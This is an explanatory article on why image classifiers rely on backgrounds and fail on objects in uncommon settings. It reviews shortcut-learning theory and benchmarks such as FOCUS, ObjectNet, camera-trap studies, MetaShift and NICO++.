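# Measuring how image classifiers fail when objects appear in uncommon settings

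## Why image classifiers learn the background

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for what it shows, such as "cow" or "ship". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. They do well on photographs like the ones they learned from, and worse when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar place, at night or in bad weather. A photograph's setting is its place, weather and time of day. A setting is uncommon for a kind of object if the object rarely appears there, either in the world (a ship on grass) or only in the training images. The failure starts with the training photographs, although they do not explain all of it.

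### From pixels to labels

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and parts of objects, and the last layer before the output produces a list of numbers, called deep features, that represents the whole image. The list does not separate object from background. One number may be high when the picture contains a horned head, and another when it contains grass. The output layer computes a score for each label by multiplying every deep feature by a weight specific to that label and adding up the results. The network then picks the label with the highest score. If the "cow" label has a positive weight for the grass feature, grass raises the cow score even when the picture contains no cow.

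Image classifiers get their weights from training, very often on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives its full size as 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Most researchers use "ImageNet" to mean a subset with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories.

Standard training minimises the average error over all of these images. The error is usually measured by the log-loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The training algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss. This loss depends only on the probabilities the network gives, not on how it arrived at them, so a weight on grass counts as much as a weight on horns if both lower the loss by the same amount. A few cows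 on beaches barely change the average. The usual test doesn't reveal whether the network relies on grass or horns either, because it uses held-out images from the same collection, in which cows also tend to appear on grass.

### How a search for "ship" ties ships to water

Kattakinda and Feizi (2021), in *FOCUS*, attribute the problem to how people build image datasets. A web search for "ship" returns ships on water, and a ship on grass is extremely unlikely to appear among the top results. In a dataset scraped from those results, the label is therefore statistically linked to water. Kattakinda and Feizi used deliberately odd search queries to gather the FOCUS dataset, which shows ten familiar objects in common and uncommon settings. The choice of labels can add further links. ImageNet has one label for airliners and one for military planes, neither of which usually sits on water, so it contains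 hardly any planes on water, though seaplanes are not that unusual.

The link between objects and their usual backgrounds is hard to remove. Kattakinda and Feizi searched for phrases like "ship on grass" to break it, but by their first published count, 1,728 of their 1,931 ship photographs still contain water.

This kind of link is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training images but can break when the setting changes. The water is a spurious feature because it is correlated with the label but is not part of the object. The hull is part of the object, so it is a core feature.

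ImageNet has no labels for setting, so Kattakinda and Feizi trained classifiers to add them. They took a pretrained ResNet50, a widely used network, gave it a new output layer for each of time of day, weather and location, and trained these layers on FOCUS. To check the results, they had people annotate 5,000 random ImageNet photographs. The classifiers' labels matched the annotators' 74% of the time for time of day, 71% for weather and 75% for location. According to the classifiers' labels, darkness and bad weather were "severely underrepresented" in the ImageNet training images.

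A quarter or more of the labels are in dispute, so the exact shares are not very reliable, but the result is still good evidence that night and bad weather are rare in ImageNet. Random mistakes would make night look more common than it is, because when nearly all photographs show daytime, a classifier mislabels more day scenes as night than night scenes as day. A systematic bias towards "day" could make night look rarer than it is, and such a bias is conceivable because only about 5% of the images in FOCUS are night scenes.

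### Cow or camel

A classifier can ignore a correlation in its data, and whether using it helps depends on what other information the classifier has. A small calculation with invented figures shows this, using the standard example of two labels, cow and camel, and two backgrounds, grass and sand.

Suppose that half of the photographs show cows and half camels, and that the background matches the animal in 95% of them. When the background is grass, the odds of a cow are then 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. If the network also identifies the animal correctly from its shape 80% of the time, a cow-like shape gives odds of 4 to 1 for a cow. The best possible classifier multiplies the two odds, which is equivalent to adding their natural logarithms. These log-odds are ln 19 = 2.94 for the background and ln 4 = 1.39 for the shape.

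For a cow on a beach, if the network reads the shape correctly, the total for "cow" is 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.55, which corresponds to a probability of 17%, so the answer is "camel". If it misreads the shape, the total is −4.33 and the answer is still "camel". The classifier gets every mismatched photograph wrong and every matched one right. Its accuracy over the whole collection is 95%, compared with 80% using shape alone, so standard training does not move the network away from this solution.

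If the network now reads the shape correctly 98% of the time, the shape's log-odds are ln 49 = 3.89. The cow on the beach then scores 3.89 − 2.94 = 0.95, a probability of 72%, so the classifier answers "cow". It goes by the shape whenever shape and background disagree.

| Shape read correctly | Log-odds from shape | Total for a cow on sand, shape read correctly | Accuracy, matched | Accuracy, mismatched | Accuracy, all images |
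|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | −1.55 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 98% | 3.89 | +0.95 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The accuracy gap, meaning accuracy in common settings minus accuracy in uncommon ones, falls from 100 percentage points to zero, while the correlation in the training images stays at 95%. Reliance on the background therefore depends on how readable the object is as well as on how strong the correlation is. In the second case, the background still affects the network's confidence even though it no longer determines the label. A correctly read cow gets a probability of 99.9% on grass and 72% on sand.

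In actual photographs, the amount of visual evidence an object provides varies. A clear side view of a cow provides far more than a brown speck near the horizon, so the same classifier may rely on the cow's shape in one picture and on the background in another.

Adding the log-odds is valid only if the two cues are independent given the label. Among photographs of cows, for example, the background must not help predict whether the network will identify the shape correctly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, impose the same condition on the tasks they study. In their example with handwritten digits, they pick the label first and then a "background colour", regardless of which particular digit they have drawn from that class. Photographs can violate this condition because the setting can affect how clearly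 the shape appears. Fog hides the animal, and cows on beaches may stand further from the camera than cows in fields. When the condition fails, one has to work out the reliability of the shape separately for each setting.

### Shortcut learning and simplicity bias

The calculation describes an ideal classifier that weights each cue by how informative it is. In most photographs that look clear to a person, the animal's shape is enough to identify it. An ideal classifier that had learned to recognize shape would give the background almost no weight, but trained networks often use the background anyway.

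The usual description of this behaviour comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test images from the same distribution as the training images but fails on images from a different distribution, called out-of-distribution images. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes around. Geirhos and colleagues point out that nothing in the training images marks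 shape as the intended rule. They also cite a similar failure on a photograph of a green hillside with no animals, which a network described as a herd of grazing sheep.

One possible reason classifiers learn position rather than shape is simplicity bias, which Mucsányi and colleagues define as a built-in preference of learning systems for simpler cues over complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme case, using a dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicts the label perfectly by itself. The trained network relied only on the simple feature. Its performance stayed perfect when all 249 others were scrambled, but fell to chance when the simple one was scrambled. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes a limitation of such evidence. There is no general definition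 of a "feature", so the demonstrations use semi-synthetic images with features planted by hand.

The cow-or-camel calculation raises the question of whether networks use the background more than an ideal classifier would. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) study this question in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the image). An ideal classifier responds only to predictivity, and they define shortcut bias as any reliance on a feature beyond the ideal classifier's. On synthetic data, linear models showed little of this bias, networks with a single nonlinear hidden layer showed it, and deeper networks showed more. In another test, a ResNet18 (a smaller relative of ResNet50) classified images that contained a coloured circle and a coloured square.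 When the circle was larger, the network relied more on it, even though the square's colour predicted the label better. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than objects do, so this effect of size may be a good part of why classifiers learn the background.

They then trained networks on Waterbirds, a benchmark of land and water birds against land and water backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. By the calculation above, the bird has a weight of ln 99 = 4.60 and should outweigh any background that matches the label less than 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy on mismatched images fell steeply, far more than the ideal classifier's. It recovered somewhat when the researchers enlarged the bird, blanked out parts of the background or removed the background's colour.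 This is the most informative evidence on why networks prefer the background, because it directly measures how much more they rely on it than the ideal classifier does, and uses naturalistic images.

Hermann and colleagues also derive how availability and predictivity trade off in a wide two-layer network, under several approximations. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is availability and μ grows with predictivity, but the theorem does not give the size of the difference. If the background is right 95% of the time and the shape 98%, μ is about 1.64 for the background and 2.05 for the shape. The background would then have more influence if it were more than about 1.25 times as available as the shape, even though the shape is more predictive.

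### Why training does not correct the preference

Neither of these explanations covers every case. Nagarajan and colleagues observe that in earlier theories, the core feature was either unreliable, as in the 80% row of the table, or harder to learn than the spurious one. They built tasks without either problem, where the core feature determines the label and a straight boundary separates the classes. Classifiers still failed out of distribution, and failed more as the training correlation grew. They attribute this to two skews that a spurious correlation introduces into the data, one geometric and one statistical. They show that linear classifiers ignore the spurious feature in such tasks when both skews are absent.

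*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of one way this can happen. Each input is a list of 300 numbers. The first is +10 or −10 and matches the label in 90% of the training examples. The second is +1 or −1 and always matches the label. The other 298 are noise. A linear model could classify every example correctly using only the second number. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but it was right on fewer than 40% of the examples in a test set where the first number matched the label only 10% of the time.

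This happens because the log-loss keeps shrinking as the scores move further to the correct side of the boundary, by a distance called the margin. On data like these, gradient descent therefore moves towards the classifier that achieves a given margin on every training example with the smallest weights. A weight of 0.1 on the first number gives the same margin as a weight of 1 on the second, so using the first keeps the weights smaller. The model then fits the hundred or so exceptions using the random noise unique to each. The noise is different in new examples, so accuracy on new exceptions was only about 30%, against about 90% on new examples that follow the rule. Puli and colleagues prove that this pattern arises whenever the exceptions are few enough, the spurious feature is large enough and there is enough noise. Under these conditions, a network can correctly label every cow on a beach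 in its training set by memorising those particular pictures, while learning little about cows.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) extend the theory to networks that learn their own features in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They study a two-layer network whose label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign or opposite signs, so neither input is useful alone. A third input agrees with the label most of the time. They prove that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. Most examples then have a large margin and contribute little to further learning, and the true rule stays suppressed. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third input agrees with the label and to 0% on the exceptions, even with roughly enough data to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink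 towards zero as the inputs grow in dimension. For a fixed correlation, like the 95% in the cow-or-camel example, they have only preliminary evidence, but there the network seems to learn the true rule eventually while keeping the spurious feature.

In the linear toy model of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a spurious feature such as the background prevails over a core feature such as the object when β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>. Here β<sub>s</sub> and β<sub>c</sub> are the strengths of the spurious and core features in the input, and α is the share of training images in which the spurious feature matches the label. At α = 0.95, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the background prevails if it is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the object. However, strength and correlation may not be fully separate. In the experiments of *Shortcut Features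 as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label.

Many researchers credit simplicity bias with the success of neural networks on ordinary test images, according to Mucsányi and colleagues, because it steers training away from needlessly complex rules. It can also help out of distribution. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two training algorithms, plain gradient descent and Muon, on images of digits with a spurious pixel added. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent did better because it has the stronger simplicity bias and the digit was the dominant feature. As the pixel grew brighter, Muon overtook it because Muon learns both features at once.

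The amount of data also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total for a rule is the length of the rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors on each of N images. A simple rule gives the shorter total when N is small, and a longer, more accurate rule does once its savings per image add up to more than its extra length. With the cow-or-camel figures, each label takes 0.286 bits given the background and 0.141 given a shape that the network identifies correctly 98% of the time. If the shape rule took 10,000 bits more to write down (an arbitrary figure), it would give the shorter total beyond about 69,000 images. If the network identified the shape correctly only 80% of the time, the background rule would give the shorter total for any number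 of images.

The theory also predicts that, with still more data, networks will learn complicated cues that reveal which environment an image came from, and these may fail in a new one. Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits with small watermarks, where colour was the simple shortcut and the watermarks were the complicated one. They report that the networks changed features in the order the theory predicts. It is unknown whether this upper limit on data matters for photographs. Geirhos and colleagues had argued in 2020, on other grounds, that larger datasets would not make shortcuts disappear.

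### When the background is fair evidence

A fair number of researchers think it is a mistake to treat the background only as a nuisance. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to calling every frequent pairing of object and background "spurious". Their examples include a dog that is nearly impossible to identify without its owners in the picture, and a bear whose distinctive facial markings are partly hidden. They also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It labelled a tight crop of a car "plug" and the whole scene "car", but it labelled a crop of an apple "apple" and the whole scene "tennis ball".

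Taesiri and colleagues trained one classifier on the objects in a subset of ImageNet and another on the backgrounds alone. The background classifier correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong, which shows that backgrounds carry information that objects sometimes lack. But the test images also came from ImageNet, where objects appear with their usual backgrounds, so the figure doesn't measure how often backgrounds would mislead a classifier in uncommon settings. Geirhos and colleagues note that people use context too, recognising objects faster in expected surroundings, but are affected much less than networks when the context is missing.

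The cow-or-camel calculation partly supports the defenders of context. When the animal is a speck, its shape contributes log-odds near zero while the background still contributes 2.94. Following the background is then the best policy available, and it gives the right answer 95% of the time as long as the correlation holds. Grass is a spurious feature in all these pictures because it is not part of the cow, but a classifier is not always wrong to use it.

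A classifier's use of the background counts as spurious when the link between background and label can fail in the images it will be used on, and the background changes its answer even though the visible object is enough to identify. A network that labels a large, well-lit cow on a beach as a camel meets both conditions. When the cow is only a brown speck, it can't be identified without the background, so using the background is not spurious, whether the network correctly guesses "cow" in a pasture or wrongly guesses "camel" on sand. A drop in accuracy in uncommon settings is therefore evidence of spurious use only to the extent that the objects are as easy to make out there as in common settings.

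## Choosing uncommon settings and collecting photographs of them

Measuring this failure requires photographs of objects in settings where they seldom appear. Kattakinda and Feizi use combinations that are rare in the world (a ship on grass) and combinations that are rare only in training sets like ImageNet (a seaplane on water).

### Rare in the world or rare in the training images

Explaining a network's mistakes requires knowing what was rare in its training images, because the network learned only from those images. How rare a setting is in the world determines how often those mistakes will occur in use. A setting that is missing from the training images but common where people use the classifier will cause frequent errors.

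A list of uncommon settings is therefore valid only for a particular training set. "Plane on water" is uncommon in ImageNet but may be quite common in the training data for CLIP, which learned from captioned web images without ImageNet's list of labels. Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often it appears there, because the company has not released those images. Ships on grass are a safer choice for comparing models with different training data.

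Another drawback of testing with seaplanes is that they have floats or boat-shaped hulls, which airliners and fighter jets lack. A network may therefore misclassify a seaplane because it is an unfamiliar kind of aircraft, rather than because the seaplane is on water.

A setting can also be rare without being misleading. In the cow-or-camel calculation, sand was misleading because it appeared much more often with the other label. In the 2021 version of FOCUS, water appears in 89% of the ship photographs and 18% of the plane photographs, so a classifier that learned from images in these proportions would treat water as favouring a ship over a plane by about 5 to 1. Night is rare for both (9% of ships and 7% of planes), so darkness barely favours either label and lowers accuracy mainly by making the object harder to see.

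### Definitions in other benchmarks

*Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) describes many existing benchmarks with one scheme. The designer writes a yes-or-no rule based on extra information about each image, then tests on the images that satisfy it. Madras and Zemel call these images "out of context", meaning that they are unusual in the training data but not absent from it. They use "out-of-distribution" more narrowly than usual, only for images from a different domain.

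| Benchmark | Extra information | Images that go into the test |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water background | The background does not match the type of bird |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | Which camera took the picture | The camera is not one of the 245 used for training |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Date | The date is 2013 or later |
| ImageNet-A | Errors of a group of trained networks | At least one network gives the correct label a probability of 15% or less |
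| Breeds | Subtype of the object | The subtype is one reserved for testing |

Only the Waterbirds rule selects for a mismatch between object and setting. The iWildCam rule selects new places, which may be typical for the animals. The ImageNet-A rule selects images that classifiers got wrong, so low accuracy is guaranteed and doesn't measure the effect of settings. CounterAnimal, a later set of animal photographs, has a milder form of this problem because its backgrounds were chosen from those on which CLIP did worse.

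Madras and Zemel then wrote two rules of their own for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined the objects and also materials such as grass and sky. The first rule looks for context cues, meaning things that tend to appear with an object and take up more of the picture than it does. For an object Y and a possible cue C, they compute

A(C, Y) = E[Area(C) − Area(Y) | Y is present],

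the average difference between the shares of the image that the two cover, over training images that contain Y. The cue counts if A is more than 0.05. If grass filled 40% of the average cow photograph and cows filled 15%, A would be 0.25 and grass would be a cue for cows. An image with a cow is a "hard positive" if every cue for cows covers less than a set share of it, such as a tenth. An image with plenty of grass and no cow is a "hard negative".

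The second rule uses the scene's overall content, or gist. Each COCO image has five captions. A language model turns each caption into a list of numbers, and Madras and Zemel average the five lists to represent the image. An image with a cow is a hard positive if its list differs enough from the average for training images with cows.

The two rules can classify the same picture differently. Cows on pavement are out of context under the first rule, because there is no grass, but not under the second, because cows are still the main subject. In a photograph of a giraffe, white cows on the grass behind it are out of context only under the second rule.

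The choice of rule also affects how much a training method appears to help. Madras and Zemel scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image containing the object above a random image without it. They compared standard training with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the group of training images where it is currently highest. On the hard images, group DRO raised AUC from 0.691 to 0.929 on Waterbirds, from 0.865 to 0.911 under the context-cue rule, and from 0.826 to 0.849 under the gist rule. They grouped the training images by the label and its strongest context cue. These groups match the Waterbirds shift exactly but the gist shift only loosely, which probably explains much of the difference in gains.

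For nearly all of the 171 objects and materials tested, the classifiers had a higher average loss on hard images than on others. But the AUC figures come from the 12 tasks where this difference was largest under the first rule, so they describe unusually context-dependent objects. AUC also varies widely between these tasks, and under the first rule standard training reached 0.986 for aeroplanes and 0.742 for ties.

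### How Kattakinda and Feizi built FOCUS

COCO contains only the odd scenes that people happened to photograph and share. Kattakinda and Feizi searched for such scenes deliberately. They started with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images: truck, car, plane, ship, cat, dog, horse, deer, frog and bird. They then searched Microsoft's Bing for images of each object in a particular setting, using queries such as "car in rain", "ship on grass" or "deer on a street". They added synonyms to get more results, kept only images with licences that permit sharing, and collected about 37,000 images.

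Many of the results were wrong. Some lacked the object, and others showed it in a different setting from the one in the query. A query also covers only one aspect of the setting, so a result for "car in rain" arrives with no label for place or time of day. Kattakinda and Feizi therefore hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label every image for all three aspects:

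- time of day: day or night
- weather: sunny, partly cloudy, cloudy, foggy, raining or snowing
- location: any combination of forest, grass, indoors, rocks, sand, street, snow and water

Workers could also answer "none" where an aspect was unclear or no option fitted.

Workers first had to pass a test on ten images that Kattakinda and Feizi had labelled themselves. They then received batches of 23 new images and two check images with known answers. Two workers labelled each image, and the dataset keeps the labels of whichever worker did better on the check images in that batch. Two check images measure a worker's accuracy only coarsely, and careful workers must often have tied. The rule also discards disagreements between workers, which are a sign that an image is ambiguous.

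The method was cheap, at 10 to 15 cents for each image in the final set. Workers earned $0.67 per batch, which took about five minutes, plus a $30 bonus for every 100 batches. With two workers per image, labelling 37,000 images takes about 3,200 batches and costs roughly $2,200 to $3,100, depending on how many bonuses were due.

The 2022 version of FOCUS has about 21,000 images: 14,144 have no uncommon aspect, 5,974 have one, 674 have two and 21 have all three. The location is the uncommon aspect in 4,885 of the 5,974, so the dataset mostly tests uncommon locations. Estimates for uncommon weather or night use far fewer photographs, and the 21 images with all three uncommon aspects are too few for a reliable estimate.

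### What counts as uncommon in FOCUS

Kattakinda and Feizi call an object and setting an uncommon pair if FOCUS contains few photographs of them together. They add "plane on water" by hand because of ImageNet's labels. They acknowledge that the division between common and uncommon pairs is partly subjective.

The photographs in FOCUS were gathered with directed queries, so their counts can be a poor guide to how common a setting is. The number of ships on grass depends partly on how common such pictures are, but also on whether anyone searched for them, how many results Bing returned, how many had a suitable licence and how many the workers confirmed. The 2021 version has 354 photographs of planes on water, which makes water the second most frequent named location for planes, after grass (397) and ahead of streets (331). Judged by these counts, "plane on water" would have been classed as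 a common pair.

Indoor photographs show the effect of the search queries. The published list of phrases has indoor queries for six classes, such as "cat on a couch", "horse in a stable" and "plane in a hangar". It has none for ships, deer, frogs or birds, although the 2021 version of the paper mentions "frog indoors" as an example. Those four classes have between 3 and 41 indoor photographs each. Ships are surely rare indoors, but pet birds are not, so the count of 41 for birds may be low partly because the list has no indoor query for them. The list also has no phrase for rocks, so every photograph with rocks came from a search for something else.

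Raw counts also depend on the size of each class. FOCUS has 433 photographs of dogs with water and 404 of frogs with water, but it has twice as many photographs of dogs overall, so water appears in 13% of the dog photographs and 24% of the frog photographs.

The division of weather and time of day into common and uncommon hardly depends on the object. The group sizes in the 2021 version match the table of counts exactly if fog, rain and falling snow are uncommon for all ten classes, and night is uncommon for all except frogs. Cars in rain count as uncommon, although they are an everyday sight and FOCUS has more photographs of them than of the other nine classes in rain combined. This is defensible for a network trained on ImageNet, where bad weather appears to be rare for everything, but it makes "uncommon weather" a test of bad weather in general rather than of unusual pairings of object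 and weather.

A more direct definition would use the training images. Kattakinda and Feizi ran their setting classifiers on all of ImageNet, and the results could be used to estimate what share of each label's training images show each setting. The estimates would be rough, given how often those classifiers err, but they would describe the images that the tested networks learned from.

### The Gram-matrix check

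Kattakinda and Feizi also tested whether their photographs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike a network's training images, using a detector that Sastry and Oore published in 2020. Each layer of an image network has many channels, each of which responds to a particular visual pattern. A Gram matrix records how strongly every pair of channels responds together. The detector stores the range of these values over the training images of each class, and flags a new image if its values fall too far outside the ranges for the class that the network predicts.

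Uncommon settings do not appear to be what made an image unfamiliar to the detector, because it flagged photographs at similar rates in common and uncommon settings. Depending on the setting, it flagged 26 to 33% of dog photographs and 86 to 93% of plane photographs. The rates differ by at most 7 percentage points between settings within either class, but by at least 53 points between the two classes.

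One possible reason is that ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, photographed in many ways, but only two labels for aircraft. The check supports the claim that many FOCUS photographs differ from the ImageNet images the detector was fitted to. For planes this holds even in common settings, so the check does not validate the division into common and uncommon settings. A comparison of accuracy between settings should therefore stay within a class, or at least give each class the same weight in both groups. Otherwise a group with more planes could look harder for reasons unrelated to its settings.

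### Photographs staged at home

An image search can find only pictures that someone chose to take and publish. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) avoided this limit by asking workers on Mechanical Turk to take new photographs. Each worker picked an object they had at home from a list. A program then randomly chose a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 ways to turn the object, and a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). An animation on the worker's phone showed these choices.

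The main strength of this design is that it assigns objects to rooms at random. A teapot is as likely to be assigned to the bathroom as to the kitchen, so the room gives no information about the object, apart from any effect of rejected photographs. No search query can achieve this, because the photographer has already chosen where the object goes.

The design is expensive and wastes many photographs. Barbu and colleagues collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. They rejected 23% because the worker had photographed a picture on a screen, 20% because many workers shared one location, and 10% for problems such as the wrong room, with some overlap. At about 1.5 minutes per object and $10 an hour, workers' pay comes to roughly $24,000, or 48 cents per image kept, three to five times the cost of labelling FOCUS.

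ObjectNet has 313 kinds of household object, of which 113 are also ImageNet labels. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, dating from 2012 to 2018, on those 113 kinds. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet images of the same objects. Seven people who labelled ObjectNet images got about 95% right in a preliminary test, so people can recognise most of the objects.

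The rotation, viewpoint and camera all changed along with the room, so the drop does not measure reliance on the background. To separate these effects, Barbu and colleagues compared the best and worst conditions for each kind of object. They report differences of about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. But they ranked the conditions separately for each kind of object before averaging, which produces a difference by chance even when the conditions have no effect. Each kind of object has about 160 photographs, or about 40 per room. If a network's true accuracy were 29% in every room, roughly the overall score of one of the six networks, the best and worst of the four rooms would still differ by about 15 points on average. The chance difference is smaller for very easy or very hard objects, but most of the reported effect of the room could be noise. Later researchers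 cropped the photographs to the object to test reliance on the background.

Retraining gives better evidence that an unfamiliar photographic style doesn't fully explain the errors. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network on eight ObjectNet photographs per object, and accuracy rose from 29% to 39%. With 64 photographs per object, it reached only 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight examples per object had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average.

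People cannot stage a photograph of a ship on a lawn or a deer in a bedroom, so ObjectNet covers only small, safe, movable objects in four rooms. Accuracy on ObjectNet also averages over usual and unusual rooms. For example, a quarter of the assignments for a teapot place it in the kitchen.

### Wildlife cameras at unseen sites

Camera traps are another way to keep a photographer's choices from affecting the images. Biologists fix them in one spot, and heat or movement triggers the shutter. The background stays the same for months, apart from changes in weather, light and season.

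Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 randomly chosen cameras in the American Southwest. They labelled 15 kinds of animal, some single species and some broader groups such as "bird". They used ten sites for training, nine for testing and one for tuning. At the training sites, they trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd days. They had found that splitting at a single date made the test harder because vegetation and animals change with the seasons. Because all the sites were in one region, the same species appeared at each of them.

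| Images given to the network | Error at training sites | Error at unseen sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 points |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 points |

Cropping removes most of the background and halves the difference in error between seen and unseen sites. This suggests that the background causes a good part of the difference, although cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input, which helps at any site. After cropping, the error at unseen sites is still more than double the error at seen sites. The crops still contain some background, and the sites also differ in lighting, camera angle and whether the camera uses infrared or white flash.

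Beery and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so the unseen sites did not just happen to have harder animals. The network also had enough images from each training site. In a variant of the experiment with cropped images, training on all the images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at unseen sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

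The mix of species at each individual site, however, varies a great deal. A network can learn that the animals in one particular clearing are usually coyotes, which helps only at that clearing. Testing on new images from the same cameras therefore overstates how well the network will do elsewhere. Locating an animal carried over to unseen sites much better than naming it. When neighbouring frames weren't used, the detectors' error rose by about 30% at those sites, compared with about 115% for the classifier.

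The design controls who takes the picture and which species can appear. Collecting the pictures takes little crowd labour, but biologists have to visit the cameras every month and sort the images by hand. The design does not test settings that are unusual for the animal. A coyote at a desert site the network has not seen, for example, is in a new setting that is entirely usual for coyotes. The error rates therefore show how badly networks handle new backgrounds, and probably understate what would happen if the background were typical of a different animal.

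Testing in a more distant region introduces new confounds. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, note that accuracy can collapse in a new region because the backgrounds differ and because some species never appeared in training. *WildIng* (2026) compares images from the African savanna with the American images from Beery, Van Horn and Perona's study. The African images are single-animal crops that an automatic detector found with high confidence, while the American ones include dark, blurred and partly hidden animals. A difference in accuracy between the two sets would reflect both the change of continent and the difference in image quality.

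People who deploy these systems now treat unseen sites as the proper test. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) calls for this test before any operational use. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), which adapts open models to British wildlife, cites an evaluation of existing camera-trap platforms on users' own images. The platforms found a low to moderate share of the animals of each species, and the evaluation concluded that most users would still have to review the predictions. The problem from 2018 evidently persists, although this result doesn't separate the effect of backgrounds from that of other differences between users.

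### Sorting photographs by their tags

The approach that takes the least work is to use photographs that are already labelled. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) starts from Visual Genome, a collection of about 100,000 photographs in which annotators have tagged the visible objects. It groups the images of each class by tag, giving sets such as "cat with sink" and "cat with fence". There are 12,868 sets in 410 classes, with an average of about 200 images per set.

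Liang and Zou also measure how far apart two sets are. They first compute the overlap of sets X and Y as

overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|).

If 100 cat photographs contain a sink, 60 contain a faucet and 45 contain both, the sink and faucet sets overlap by 45/60, or 0.75. The method links sets that overlap by at least about 0.1 into a network, then places each set at a point in space so that strongly linked sets lie close together. The distance between two sets is the distance between their points. Sets that share many neighbours in the network also end up close together, even if they share few images.

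They used this distance to vary the difficulty of a test in which a classifier had to tell cats from dogs. The test images were always 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. In training, the cats were on sofas and beds, and only the photographs of dogs changed.

| Dogs in the training images | Distance from "dog with shelf" | Test accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|
| With cabinets or beds | 0.44 | 84.4% |
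| With bags or boxes | 0.71 | 60.5% |
| With benches or bikes | 1.12 | 35.7% |
| With boats or surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0% |

In the last row, the classifier labelled 76% of the dogs as cats. Random guessing would have mislabelled about 50%, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the result. In the training photographs, all the cats were on indoor furniture and the dogs were near water, and the classifier had evidently learned to associate indoor scenes with cats. This is some of the clearest evidence from unaltered photographs that a setting can mislead a network. Accuracy also fell with distance in the three other tasks, from 96% to 73% for horses against elephants and from 89% to 28% for cups against bowls.

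MetaShift controls the training images as well as the test images, which FOCUS and ObjectNet do not, and it needs no new photographs or labels. But only 37 of its 1,853 contexts are general ones, such as places and weather, while 1,702 are defined by the presence of another object. A tag also doesn't indicate how large or clear the dog is. Liang and Zou drop any set with fewer than about 25 images, which excludes the rarest cases. They also warn that MetaShift can inherit Visual Genome's biases, such as which people appear with which objects.

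### Filling every combination

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, combined search queries with a planned grid. They chose 80 categories of animals, plants, vehicles and other things, and ten contexts that apply to all of them, such as grass and water. They call these contexts "common", meaning shared by all categories rather than frequent. Each category also has ten contexts of its own, which can be an action, a colour, a camera angle or a companion object. They searched for more than 32,000 combinations of words and downloaded over a million images. Two annotators checked each image and kept it only if both agreed, which left 232,400 images.

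They kept less than a quarter of the downloads, compared with more than half for FOCUS, but most of the shared contexts still have at least 200 images per category. Researchers can therefore train on some contexts and test on others using the same categories, or control how strongly a category is linked to a context in the training data. The set is also large enough to train a network from scratch. However, the number of images of a combination doesn't reflect how rare it is. A dog on grass and a far stranger pairing can each have 200 images, so anyone who wants to study uncommon settings has to decide separately which combinations are uncommon.

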